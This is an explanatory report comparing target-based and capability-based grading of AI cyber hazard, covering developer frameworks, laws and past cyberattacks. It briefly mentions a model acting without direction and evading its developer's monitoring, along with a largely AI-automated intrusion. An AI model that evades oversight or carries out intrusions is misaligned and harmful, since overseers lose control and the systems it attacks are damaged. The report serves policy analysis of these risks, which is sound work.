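# Grading AI cyber hazard by target or by capability

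## What is being graded when an AI model is called a cyber hazard?

An AI model that can write software can also find mistakes in software, and some of those mistakes let an outsider break in. AI developers and governments try to rank models by how much harm this hacking ability could do, so that the more dangerous ones get stricter safeguards, and they do this in two main ways. Target-based grading ranks a model by the systems it could help attack, such as power grids or hospitals, and by the harm their failure would do. Capability-based grading ranks it by the difficulty of the hacking tasks it can perform or help with, whatever the target. The two methods often give the same result, but when they don't, the choice between them can decide whether a model is released with light safeguards, with heavy ones, or not at all.

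### The parts of an attack

Most attacks start from a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker could use against a system. For example, a garage door might open for any remote control of the same brand. An exploit is a way of using the weakness, such as buying another remote of that brand and pressing the button. The weakness need not be a programming error. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also covers weak procedures and controls, so a factory password that nobody changed qualifies. A vulnerability does no harm by itself. As the engineering society IEEE points out, harm also requires an attacker who can exploit the vulnerability and a path to reach it.

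If burglars learn about the flaw in the remotes before the manufacturer does, it is a zero-day, meaning a flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Once the flaw is publicly known, it becomes what TechTarget's *zero-day (computer)* calls an "n-day". Zero-days are much harder for an attacker to use. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) notes that finding one can take months of expert research. With an n-day, somebody else has already found the flaw, and the attacker looks for an owner who hasn't installed the fix.

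A hardened target has current patches, secure settings and active defenses, but there is no agreed standard for how much defense a target needs to count as hardened. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes several developers' policies that single out well-protected systems, and finds little agreement on what good protection means. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI.

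Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would endanger public safety, health or the economy, such as a town's water supply. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical processes, such as the controller that switches on an office's heating. NIST's *operational technology* entry lists building management and fire control systems alongside industrial ones. According to NIST, all critical infrastructure contains OT, but the two categories are not the same. Few people would call an office's heating critical, and a hospital's patient records are critical but aren't OT.

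An end-to-end attack runs from first access to the attacker's final goal, rather than covering a single stage such as breaking in. Rodriguez and colleagues use a standard seven-stage model that starts before first access: studying the target, preparing tools, delivering them, exploiting a weakness, installing software that maintains access, controlling it remotely, and carrying out the attacker's goal. Whether a human directs the work is a separate matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion, disclosed in November 2025, in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in only at critical decisions.

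That leaves uplift, the extra ability a model gives a human attacker over the tools already available. Researchers measure it by comparing how well people perform with the model and with, say, only the internet. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish capability uplift, which lets more people carry out sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, which lets attackers carry out more of them faster. The same help is usually called dual use because it can also serve defenders. A model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the people who patch them.

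### Hazard and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech treats as the same thing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that an AI system is safe, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A backyard swimming pool, for example, is a hazard. The potential harm is severe because a child could drown, but its likelihood depends largely on things other than the water, such as the fence and whether children live next door.

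For an AI model, the hazard is what the model makes possible, such as a novice breaking into a hospital network. Likelihood covers whether anyone will try and whether they will succeed. Severity is how badly patients are harmed if they do. Severity scales usually have discrete steps. The scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and defines each step separately for different kinds of harm. The UK's National Risk Register defines its top level as more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage.

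The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. Suppose one attack has a 1-in-10 chance of happening in a given year and would cost $10 million, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance and would cost $10 billion. Each has an expected cost of $1 million a year, but few governments would plan for them the same way, because a country can absorb the first and might not recover quickly from the second. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that regulators in other industries, at least for risks of death, more often set separate limits for several levels of severity than a single limit on the average.

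Those industries can attach numbers to their limits. US aviation guidance limits the probability of failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. AI has no comparable record of failures to count, and Koessler and colleagues judged estimates of its risk to be highly unreliable. They advised companies to base decisions mainly on what a model can do, which is easier to test, and to use risk estimates to help set the limits. But capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk, which also depends on how many attackers are willing to act, what resources they have, and how well society has prepared. A developer who considers only whether a model could cause a disaster, and not how likely the disaster is, may set limits that are too strict.

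Both grading methods measure hazard, but each mainly reflects one of the two parts of risk, severity and likelihood. A target-based grade reflects severity, while a capability-based grade reflects whether an attempt against a defended system would succeed, which is one factor in likelihood. Neither grade includes the number of people who would make the attempt.

### What a threshold does

A grade has consequences only when someone ties an action to it. A threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator must act, much as a town might agree to close its bridge when the river reaches a certain height. It is set in advance because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, companies have strong incentives to decide that a risk is acceptable once they have seen the results.

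In AI the sequence usually has two steps, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). First, a model becomes capable enough that it could enable extreme harm without further safeguards, which triggers closer testing and stronger protections. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further, and if it isn't, holds the model back or pauses the work. A policy with several thresholds produces tiers, which are ordered levels of hazard, each with its own safeguards.

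Some developers have measured a model's added danger against the world as it stood in 2023, others against whatever tools exist at the time of release. Under the moving baseline, a series of models can each add a little danger and together add a lot. The term "capability threshold", which is common in this literature, is also easily misread. It means a threshold stated in terms of what a model can do, rather than how much risk it creates or how much computing power went into training it. "Can help a novice attack a power grid" and "can find zero-days without help" are both capability thresholds, though the first names a target and the second a task, so you can't tell from the phrase which grading method is in use.

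### A system or a task

The unit of target-based grading is a real-world system. The grader lists systems, works out how bad the failure of each would be, and then asks whether the model would give real help to someone attacking it. Most of this requires knowledge of pumps, hospital wards and backup generators, and only the last step involves assessing the model.

Capability-based grading rates a model by the difficulty of the tasks it completes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sorts hacking tasks by the expertise they require. According to *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), the levels run from technical non-experts through experienced practitioners to nation-state actors. Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to recover a hidden piece of text. Others take place on a cyber range, a simulated network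 where an attacker can work through many steps safely. The score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that connects it to tools and keeps it on task, so a better harness can raise the score.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a scale whose levels are defined entirely by tasks. One level depends on completing an attack chain from end to end, and another on producing working demonstrations of attacks on real, catalogued flaws. The two are separate because the skills improve at different rates. No level depends on who is attacked. Perhaps for that reason, the paper recommends using the scale to inform where developers set thresholds, but not to decide a release on its own.

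Many developers grade by both target and capability. The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining analysis that works back from a catastrophe to the model with analysis that works forward from the model's abilities to possible harm. The developers' thresholds collected in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) often mix targets and tasks in a single sentence, but the tests don't always measure both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names two concerns, a severe attack on critical infrastructure and a broad advantage for attackers over defenders. It assesses both with one set of capture-the-flag challenges, rated by difficulty, in which a model gets credit only for submitting the exact hidden text. These challenges measure task performance cleanly, but any conclusion about infrastructure has to be inferred from the results.

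### Four attacks

Crossing the two units gives a grid of four cells. The attacks in it are hypothetical.

| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Vital target | An intruder reaches the pump controls of a small water plant, which sit on the open internet behind a default password. Target grade high, capability grade low. | An intruder gets into the control center of a regional power grid, past current patches, separated networks and a security team on watch. Both grades high. |
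| Minor target | A vandal defaces a chess club's website, which runs on software five years out of date. Both grades low. | A hobbyist strings together several zero-days to open up a fully patched games console and run homemade games on it. Target grade low, capability grade high. |

The methods agree about the grid control center and the chess club, but for different reasons. If the grid's operator let its defenses lapse until a default password was enough to get in, the capability grade for that attack would fall to the bottom of the scale, but the target grade would not change, because just as many homes would lose power.

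Target-based and capability-based graders would disagree about a model that can break into a poorly secured water plant but can't do anything harder. A capability-based grader would put it in a low tier, and has a reasonable argument for doing so: a teenager with a search engine could already get in, so the model adds almost no uplift, and the plant is what needs fixing. But this argument considers only one attacker at one plant. A model that tries the same password at every small plant in a country overnight provides a great deal of throughput uplift without performing a difficult task. A scale based only on difficulty also can't record uplift that accumulates across many novices. The Frontier Model Forum lists as an open question how to treat that kind of uplift compared with uplift that helps one actor carry out one large attack.

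The console is the reverse case. A target-based grader gives the model a low grade because the console is a toy. A capability-based grader replies that the console hardly matters, because finding several unknown flaws in a hardened product and making them work together is a rare skill, and someone who has it could attack phones or company servers next. This is convincing if the skill carries over, but attacking a grid control center may require knowledge of breakers and industrial controllers that can't be learned by hacking a console. If hacking skill transfers well, the disagreement over the console mostly disappears, because a sensible list of what the model could attack would already include more important targets. The disagreement over the water plant doesn't depend on transfer and will last as long as vital systems are protected by weak passwords.

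### No fixed target, no fixed consequence

Both disputes arise because general-purpose models can be used in so many settings. A nuclear plant has one job at one site, so its engineers can list what might go wrong there. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that general models have no such defined setting, and that the number of possible uses makes their risk intractable to evaluate. Khlaaf proposes a remedy from self-driving cars, in which the developer specifies the conditions under which the system should work properly, and assessors look for hazards within and at the edge of those conditions. This is good advice for a product whose maker decides where it runs. It helps much less with hacking, where the attacker chooses the setting, so a target-based grader has to guess which of the world's systems an attacker will pick.

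Grading the skill avoids that guess but doesn't show how much harm an attack would do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that cyberattacks lead to harm less directly than chemical, biological and nuclear weapons do, because the harm depends on what the attacker targets. The same exploit might shut down a hospital or a chess club. Rodriguez and colleagues observed that defenders have a similar problem, because a high score on a reverse-engineering challenge (working out how a program functions without its source code) doesn't show an organization what to protect.

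In practice, each method needs information from the other. A grader who sorts by target has to know how hard vital systems are to break into and how skilled the model is in order to say which ones it endangers. To justify putting one level of difficulty in a stricter tier than another, a grader who sorts by capability has to know what kinds of systems each level has protected.

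## Which method do safety frameworks and laws use?

Developers mostly grade models by capability, while legislators mostly define the harm they want to prevent and leave the grading to developers. Strict target-based grading, which means listing the vital systems and working out which of them a model endangers, is rare in both frameworks and laws. Power grids and hospitals usually appear in the explanation of why a threshold exists and seldom in the threshold itself.

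The developers' documents are called frontier AI frameworks, where "frontier" means the most capable models. In a framework, a company sets out which dangers it watches for, what level of model ability would make it act, and what it would then do. Companies began writing them voluntarily, but since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to publish one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed that rule. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum has a framework and treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

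### Four kinds of threshold

Suppose a developer worries that criminals will use its model to shut down a hospital's computers. A compute threshold would apply to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. A risk threshold would apply once the developer estimated the yearly chance of such a shutdown at more than, say, 1 in 1,000. A capability threshold would apply once the model could get through a well-defended office network by itself. An outcome threshold would apply once the model gave a criminal gang substantial help with the hospital attack.

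The Frontier Model Forum compared these four types of threshold in February 2026. Compute is the easiest to measure, but a model trained with more of it isn't always more dangerous. A risk threshold limits what people worry about, but it depends on estimates that are still unreliable. Outcome thresholds connect a model directly to real harm, but it is hard to write scenarios that are both comprehensive and realistic. A developer that plans for an attack on a hospital may overlook one on the company that handles the hospital's prescriptions.

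Capability thresholds became the most common type because they are a workable compromise. According to the Forum, they track risk better than computing power does, and developers can measure a capability more easily than a risk. The Forum also considers computing power useful as a first filter. A developer would look closely only at models above a certain size, then compare each one with a reference model to see whether its capabilities had materially changed.

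Most frameworks contain some version of two cyber thresholds. A model crosses one if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other if it can carry out an end-to-end attack with no human involved. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-days as a major step up. These criteria don't depend on who the victim is. The frameworks contain little about highly skilled attackers, such as state hacking groups. One reason the Forum gives is that experts may get less immediate value from the tools, though it acknowledges that these groups may be able to do the most harm.

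Developers consider vital targets before setting thresholds, during threat modeling, when they work out who might misuse a model and how. The Forum recommends starting from the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, and looking at precedents such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world from Ukraine in 2017. The developer then looks for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. The Forum lists five tasks for testers to check: planning an attack, finding a new zero-day, writing complex malware, gaining deeper access inside a system, and attacking a hardened target without human help.

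This process replaces the power grid with "a hardened target". The substitution is sensible if attackers fail to black out cities mainly because they lack those five skills. It works badly for a small water plant with a default password, which someone could attack without any of those skills.

### What the thresholds contain

The table below breaks down ten cyber thresholds by task, attacker, target and damage. A dash means the threshold doesn't specify that element. The first two rows come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework, but it was still applying these two thresholds in September 2026. The other rows use the wording the Forum collected in January 2026.

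| Threshold | Task | Attacker | Target | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks or the discovery and use of flaws | — | Reasonably hardened, for whole attacks | — |
| OpenAI, Critical | Build zero-day exploits of every severity with no human help, or devise and carry out new attack strategies from a broad goal | — | Many hardened "critical systems", or any hardened targets | — |
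| Amazon | Find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Moderately skilled | — | — |
| Anthropic (since replaced) | Enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, for example by chaining zero-days | — | — | Destructive |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks | — | — | Extra expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Automate a break-in from end to end | — | A company-sized network with best-practice protection | — |
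| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and reliably exploit critical zero-days before defenders can patch them | — | Popular, well-secured software | — |
| Meta, Cyber 3 | Run long-form fraud and scams at scale | — | Individuals or companies | Widespread economic damage |
| Microsoft, High | Help create and conduct attacks, for example with complex malware | Low to medium skill | Critical infrastructure, among others | Highly disruptive or destructive |
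| Microsoft, Critical | Help find and exploit major flaws, or develop and carry out new strategies | Low skill for the flaws; expert and well resourced for the strategies | Hardened, for the new strategies | — |

All ten rows list a task. Seven also list a target, but five of those mostly describe how well defended the target is. Only Microsoft's High level clearly refers to critical infrastructure. The damage column is empty in six rows.

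If a model reaches OpenAI's High level, the company must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The framework lists the harm behind each level in a separate column. For High, OpenAI worries that attackers will gain ground on defenders as existing kinds of attack become automated and more numerous. For Critical, it worries that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe, and it gives military systems, industrial systems and its own infrastructure as possible targets.

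The framework includes OpenAI's own computers alongside an army's. OpenAI's stated reason is that a model able to act for long periods without direction, and to evade the company's monitoring, could leave it unable to track any other danger. So OpenAI did consider which systems matter most, but a tester checking whether a model has reached Critical works from the capability column, which doesn't mention armies or factories. In a later post, OpenAI came closer to naming targets when it described High as including help with stealthy "enterprise or industrial intrusion operations". The framework's definition of High has no equivalent phrase.

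Microsoft's framework has four levels, from Low to Critical. High includes infrastructure as a target, but Critical refers to hardened targets instead. At High, the model helps people of low to medium skill. At Critical, it either helps a low-skilled person exploit major flaws or enables well-resourced experts to do something new. Moving from High to Critical therefore means less skilled users or harder tasks, with no stated change in how much is at stake.

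Two of Meta's three thresholds describe difficulty, although the Forum classifies all three as outcome thresholds. One covers networks protected by best practices, and Meta's example is a network that is fully patched and requires more than a password to log in. That network could belong to a hospital chain or a furniture retailer. Another requires the model to exploit zero-days before anyone can patch them, but the software only has to be popular and secure. The fraud threshold is the only one mainly about damage, and fraud doesn't require breaking into anything.

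The Forum classifies Google DeepMind's threshold as a capability threshold, but it doesn't specify a task that a tester could set. It is closer to a risk threshold because "expected harm" includes likelihood as well as severity. It could cover the water plant as easily as the power grid. Two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results show that a model has crossed the threshold, because the wording doesn't specify how much harm is severe or how to estimate it.

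Amazon's threshold describes the attacker most precisely, as a person with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. It compares the model's help with whatever research and tools are publicly available, so a model might fall below the threshold simply because someone else had published an equally good hacking tool. OpenAI instead uses a fixed comparison, tracking a category of danger only if people couldn't already cause the harm with the tools available at a set date, and it gives 2021 as an example.

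Anthropic has moved cyber offense out of its main policy and into a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements and which grades model capabilities in tiers. The version of the main policy that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and misaligned AI systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

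Two other developers have used test scores as triggers. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, promised in 2024 to adopt a full set of dangerous-capability tests once a model scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public programming test. In 2025 xAI, the maker of Grok, made release depend on the model answering fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests that testers put to it. Both scores are easy to check, but Magic's measures general programming ability and xAI's measures how well the safeguards hold, so neither shows what an attacker could break into.

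### What "critical" means

The word "critical" has several meanings in these documents. For OpenAI and Microsoft, it names the top level. In Meta's zero-day threshold, it describes a flaw and is the highest severity rating that security teams use. In law, it usually describes infrastructure. OpenAI also applies it to systems, where its meaning is unclear.

A "hardened real-world critical system" could be infrastructure, such as the control center of a power grid, or software that many people depend on, such as a web browser. The framework supports both readings. Its column on harm mentions industrial and military systems, which suggests infrastructure, but the same sentence is about exploits for "all software". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) repeats the threshold without listing the systems that count.

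The software reading fits better with what OpenAI has done. When OpenAI placed its Astra model in the Critical tier, the expert-led tests it described in *Path to Astra* (2026) involved a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its plain-language summary of the threshold referred to "many well-protected systems" and omitted the word "critical". This doesn't settle the question, because a model can also reach the top tier by carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, and that half of the threshold doesn't mention critical systems.

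If "critical systems" means infrastructure, a developer would need evidence about equipment such as breakers and pumps before relying on that part of the threshold. If it means important software, evidence about a browser is enough, and the threshold mainly measures difficulty, with a reminder that the software should be important. Browsers are a reasonable choice because hospitals and utilities use the same ones as everyone else.

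On both readings, though, OpenAI's wording also requires the system to be hardened, so adding "critical" makes the threshold harder to reach. A target-based grader would want a model to count as dangerous if it can attack systems that are either well defended or vital. A model that could break into every badly defended water plant in a country would not meet this part of OpenAI's definition, no matter how many people the plants served.

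### What the laws cover

The clearest example of a vital target in AI legislation is California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but which never took effect. One of the "critical harms" it defined was mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them. The bill counted infrastructure as critical if its loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, public health or safety. Both the target and the harm had to qualify, so an attack that cost retailers a billion dollars would have fallen outside the cyber clause, though the bill also had a catch-all for harms of comparable severity.

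Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he criticized the bill for singling out models by their cost and size, whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings, but did not object to the infrastructure clause.

California's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 without the infrastructure clause. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This definition applies regardless of the type of target, and the law doesn't set a level of hacking skill. It requires large developers to define their own thresholds, which may be tiered, for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk.

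But SB 53 does restrict how the harm comes about. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. Suppose a gang uses a model to shut down a hospital network and 60 patients die. The law covers this kind of harm if the model ran the attack by itself, but the cyber clause doesn't apply if gang members directed it step by step. The mostly automated intrusion disclosed in November 2025 would be hard to classify because people still made the critical decisions. SB 1047 would have avoided this difficulty for attacks on infrastructure, because it also covered precise instructions to a human attacker.

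This gap is odd because help for unskilled humans is one of the two things most developers' cyber thresholds cover. On this point, the voluntary frameworks cover more than the law they now help developers comply with.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a different threshold from SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 used 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments largely adopted California's approach. Like SB 53, the act has no list of vital targets.

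European law refers to critical infrastructure, but mostly in rules that apply after an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents. These are incidents that directly or indirectly cause a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. A single death is enough, compared with more than 50 in California. The threshold can be low because meeting it requires a company only to file a report, not to withhold a model. The infrastructure criterion is stricter than it first appears, since a two-day blackout is serious but arguably not irreversible.

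The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, explains how companies can comply with the AI Act. It ranks incidents partly by target. A company that signs the Code has two days to make its first report of a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, compared with ten days for a death. For risks assessed in advance, the Code considers target, attacker and task. It defines cyber offense as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems", and gives critical infrastructure as its example. It adds that a model might do this by, for instance, finding flaws automatically or lowering the barriers for attackers. However, the Code requires companies to define their risk tiers by what models can do, and to make those tiers measurable.

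OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the EU, and keeps it separate from its *Preparedness Framework*. The governance framework's definition of serious harm follows California's, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Its description of cyber offense stays close to the EU Code's, including the mention of critical systems, but omits the example of critical infrastructure. Its three cyber tiers are based almost entirely on capability. The top tier repeats the *Preparedness Framework*'s Critical threshold, and the middle tier repeats most of the High threshold and adds an attacker, "small organizations".

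The two OpenAI documents define serious harm very differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 40 times as many people and 200 times as much money as in the legal document. If OpenAI had derived its capability thresholds from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent, those in the legal document should be much lower. But the top tiers are the same in both documents, and the middle tiers are nearly the same.

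The same capability threshold could serve for both the legal limit and OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because a model that can attack hardened targets by itself might cause either amount of damage, depending on who uses it. But then the threshold doesn't measure the amount of damage. An attack that killed 200 people would be four times the legal limit and far below OpenAI's definition, and the tiers don't show which models could cause at most that much damage.

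### Why developers and legislators differ

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before the model has harmed anyone, so it needs a test it can run in a laboratory within weeks. That means giving the model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. OpenAI tracks a category of danger only if it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for severe harm. A company can't test a model by having it black out a real city, and even a good replica of one utility's control system would reveal little about another's.

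Legislators, by contrast, have to justify a restriction to people who have never heard of a zero-day. A threshold of fifty deaths needs no explanation. It also doesn't go out of date, whereas a hacking task that takes rare skill this year may be routine by the time a bill passes. The Forum warns that today's advanced capability may become ordinary defensive practice. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and most legislatures could not amend a statute even once in that time. For this reason, when Anthropic proposed a federal transparency law, it advised against locking in specific technical approaches.

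Legislators also had developers' existing frameworks to work from. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. It was natural for lawmakers to require a kind of document that already existed and to add a definition of the harm it should address. The legislature decides what counts as a catastrophe and leaves the developer to determine which abilities could lead to one. OpenAI's matching tiers suggest that the connection developers draw between the two can be loose.

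Laws and safety frameworks don't divide cleanly between the two methods. SB 53 includes a capability requirement in its definition of harm, because a model can meet the condition about human oversight only if it can act alone. The EU Code also combines both methods. Google DeepMind defines its threshold entirely by harm and specifies no test. Anthropic has also moved away from fixed tests, explaining that it can't yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety at each threshold. Unlike a hacking score, such an argument can take vital targets into account, but Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

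A model that can get into every small water plant with a default password, but can't do anything harder, could meet some of these thresholds and not others. Meta's first two would not apply, because neither the plants nor their software is well protected. Nor would Amazon's, because a default password is not a new, high-value flaw. OpenAI's High level could apply if a default password counts as an "operationally relevant" vulnerability, which it probably should, since it lets attackers in. Microsoft's High level could apply if the model's help was meaningful, and Google DeepMind's could apply if enough people were likely to get hurt. Under SB 53, the danger would count as catastrophic if the model could act alone and more than 50 people might be seriously injured in one incident. The definition doesn't make clear whether poisoning a hundred towns would be one incident or a hundred.

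A model that can chain zero-days in a fully patched console would meet or come close to several of the developers' thresholds, including Meta's for zero-days in popular software. A hacked console is not a catastrophe under any statute, so the laws would apply only if the model's skill could also kill people or destroy a great deal of property. The developer has to judge whether it could.

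## Do harder attacks do more damage?

The record of real attacks doesn't show that harder attacks reliably do more damage. In 2021 criminals disrupted fuel supplies along the US East Coast after getting in with one password. In 2025 a far more inventive attack stopped a turbine at a Polish power plant, but no customer lost heat or electricity. If harder attacks did reliably do more damage, a developer could infer damage from difficulty, and the choice between the two grading methods would hardly matter.

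The table places eleven attacks on both scales. The skill ratings are rough judgments based on published accounts.

| Attack | Skill needed | Target | Measured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered 2010 | Very high | Iranian uranium enrichment plant | About 1,000 centrifuges, by outside estimates |
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | High | Three regional power companies | About 225,000 customers without power for hours |
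| Ukraine's grid, 2016 | High | Kyiv transmission substation | Part of the city without power for about an hour |
| NotPetya, 2017 | High | Ukrainian businesses | About $10 billion worldwide |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Low to get in | Fuel pipeline | Six-day shutdown, widespread shortages |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Low | Water authority | No interruption to service |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Low to get in, higher afterward | Medical claims and payments | Weeks of disruption, 192.7 million people's data |
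| GTG-1002, 2025 | Fairly high, mostly automated | Government agencies and technology companies | Stolen information |
| Polish heat and power plant, 2025 | High | Heat for 50,000 residents | Brief outage inside the plant |
| Monterrey, 2026 | Moderate, mostly automated | Water utility | Office network compromised |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | High, automated | Platform for sharing AI models | Break-in at a company not classed as vital |

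### Easy attacks on vital systems

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. In May 2021 a Russian criminal group called DarkSide encrypted its office computers and demanded a ransom. A month later, chief executive Joseph Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the intruders had probably used an old remote-access account that was no longer supposed to be active (*Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). The account required only a password, though Blount insisted it was a complicated one (*Portman Presses President and CEO of Colonial Pipeline on Gaps in Cybersecurity*, committee press release).

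Investigators had found no evidence by then that DarkSide reached the OT that runs the pipeline. Colonial had shut the pipeline down because for days nobody could rule that out. Blount told the senators that even a 1% chance of a compromise would have justified the shutdown. It lasted six days and led to emergency declarations in Washington, D.C., and 17 states, according to Axios' *Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack's unexpected legacy* (2023). Nearly 16,000 gas stations ran out of fuel. Easterly and Fanning (2023), in *The Attack on Colonial Pipeline*, recall panicked drivers filling bags with fuel.

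DarkSide encrypted some office computers, but the company's caution and drivers' panic turned that into a regional fuel shortage. A score for hacking difficulty doesn't measure either reaction. A target-based grader who knew how much of the region's fuel went through one company's pipes would have predicted the damage more accurately.

Change Healthcare, which handles claims and payments for pharmacies, doctors and hospitals, had a similar weakness. *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (2024) says that criminals used stolen login details on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication. They then moved through the network "in more sophisticated ways" and encrypted its systems nine days after getting in, so the low skill rating applies only to the initial entry. Change Healthcare's owner, UnitedHealth Group, cut the company's data centers off from the outside to stop the attack from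 spreading, which Witty, UnitedHealth's chief executive, admitted was extremely disruptive.

Pharmacists had to submit claims by hand, and at least one rural practice struggled to pay its staff. By late April UnitedHealth had advanced more than $6.5 billion to doctors and hospitals in loans and early payments, a figure that reflects how much cash had stopped moving rather than how much anyone lost. The company also paid a $22 million ransom (Southwick, 2024). The attack affected the data of 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to the final count in PYMNTS's *US Health Dept Says UnitedHealth Hack Impacted 192.7 Million Consumers’ Data*. The American Hospital Association's news service called it the most consequential cyberattack ever on US health care (AHA, 2024).

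Target-based grading works in this case only if the grader thought of Change Healthcare beforehand. Someone listing vital health systems would start with hospitals and might never get to the company that processes their bills.

The attack on Aliquippa, a small city near Pittsburgh, resembles the hypothetical water plant with a default password. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took control of a booster station belonging to the city's water authority, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *CyberAv3ngers Compromise Unitronics PLCs*. The authority switched to manual operation. *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reported no known risk to the drinking water. The same campaign compromised at least 75 industrial controllers, including at least 34 in US water systems.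 All of them had a default password or no password, according to CISA's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023).

The target was vital and the attack was easy, but the authority's staff could still run the system by hand, and nobody went without water. The hackers disabled the controllers and displayed an anti-Israel message on their screens, though the agency warned that the same access could have allowed more serious physical effects. Aliquippa counts against target-based grading too, because a high grade for the target was little help in predicting the effects of an attack.

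Attacks on other utilities have done varying amounts of damage. When ransomware hit a control server at the water plant in Minot, North Dakota, in March 2026, staff worked manually for about 16 hours and the water stayed safe. An attack in Køge, Denmark, burst a main pipeline. Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial security team at the Russian company Kaspersky, describes both cases in *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity. Q2 2026* (2026). The World Economic Forum (2026) describes a US government advisory about attacks on industrial devices exposed to the internet. Several of those attacks caused disruption and financial loss.

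Many of the most important systems are not among the best defended, which makes an attack's difficulty a much worse guide to the damage it does. Kaspersky ICS CERT says the main reason is money. Water utilities are often small organizations that can't afford much security, and the amount a town can spend protecting its water depends little on how many people drink it. In 2023 a group of US states and water associations persuaded a federal appeals court to block mandatory cybersecurity audits of water utilities.

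### Hard attacks on vital systems

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. Its makers used four zero-days and understood in detail how centrifuges fail. The malware spread to tens of thousands of computers worldwide, but they had designed it to do damage only at Natanz. They used some of their skill to contain the damage, since a government capable of such a precise attack usually has diplomatic reasons to avoid harming other targets.

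The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in December 2015 had spent months studying the power companies' networks. Engineers restored the supply within hours, largely by operating substation equipment by hand. A second attack a year later used malware built specifically for grid equipment and caused a shorter blackout. Both are among the most skilled attacks on a civilian power grid, but each affected far fewer people than the Colonial Pipeline attack, in which the attackers logged in with a compromised password.

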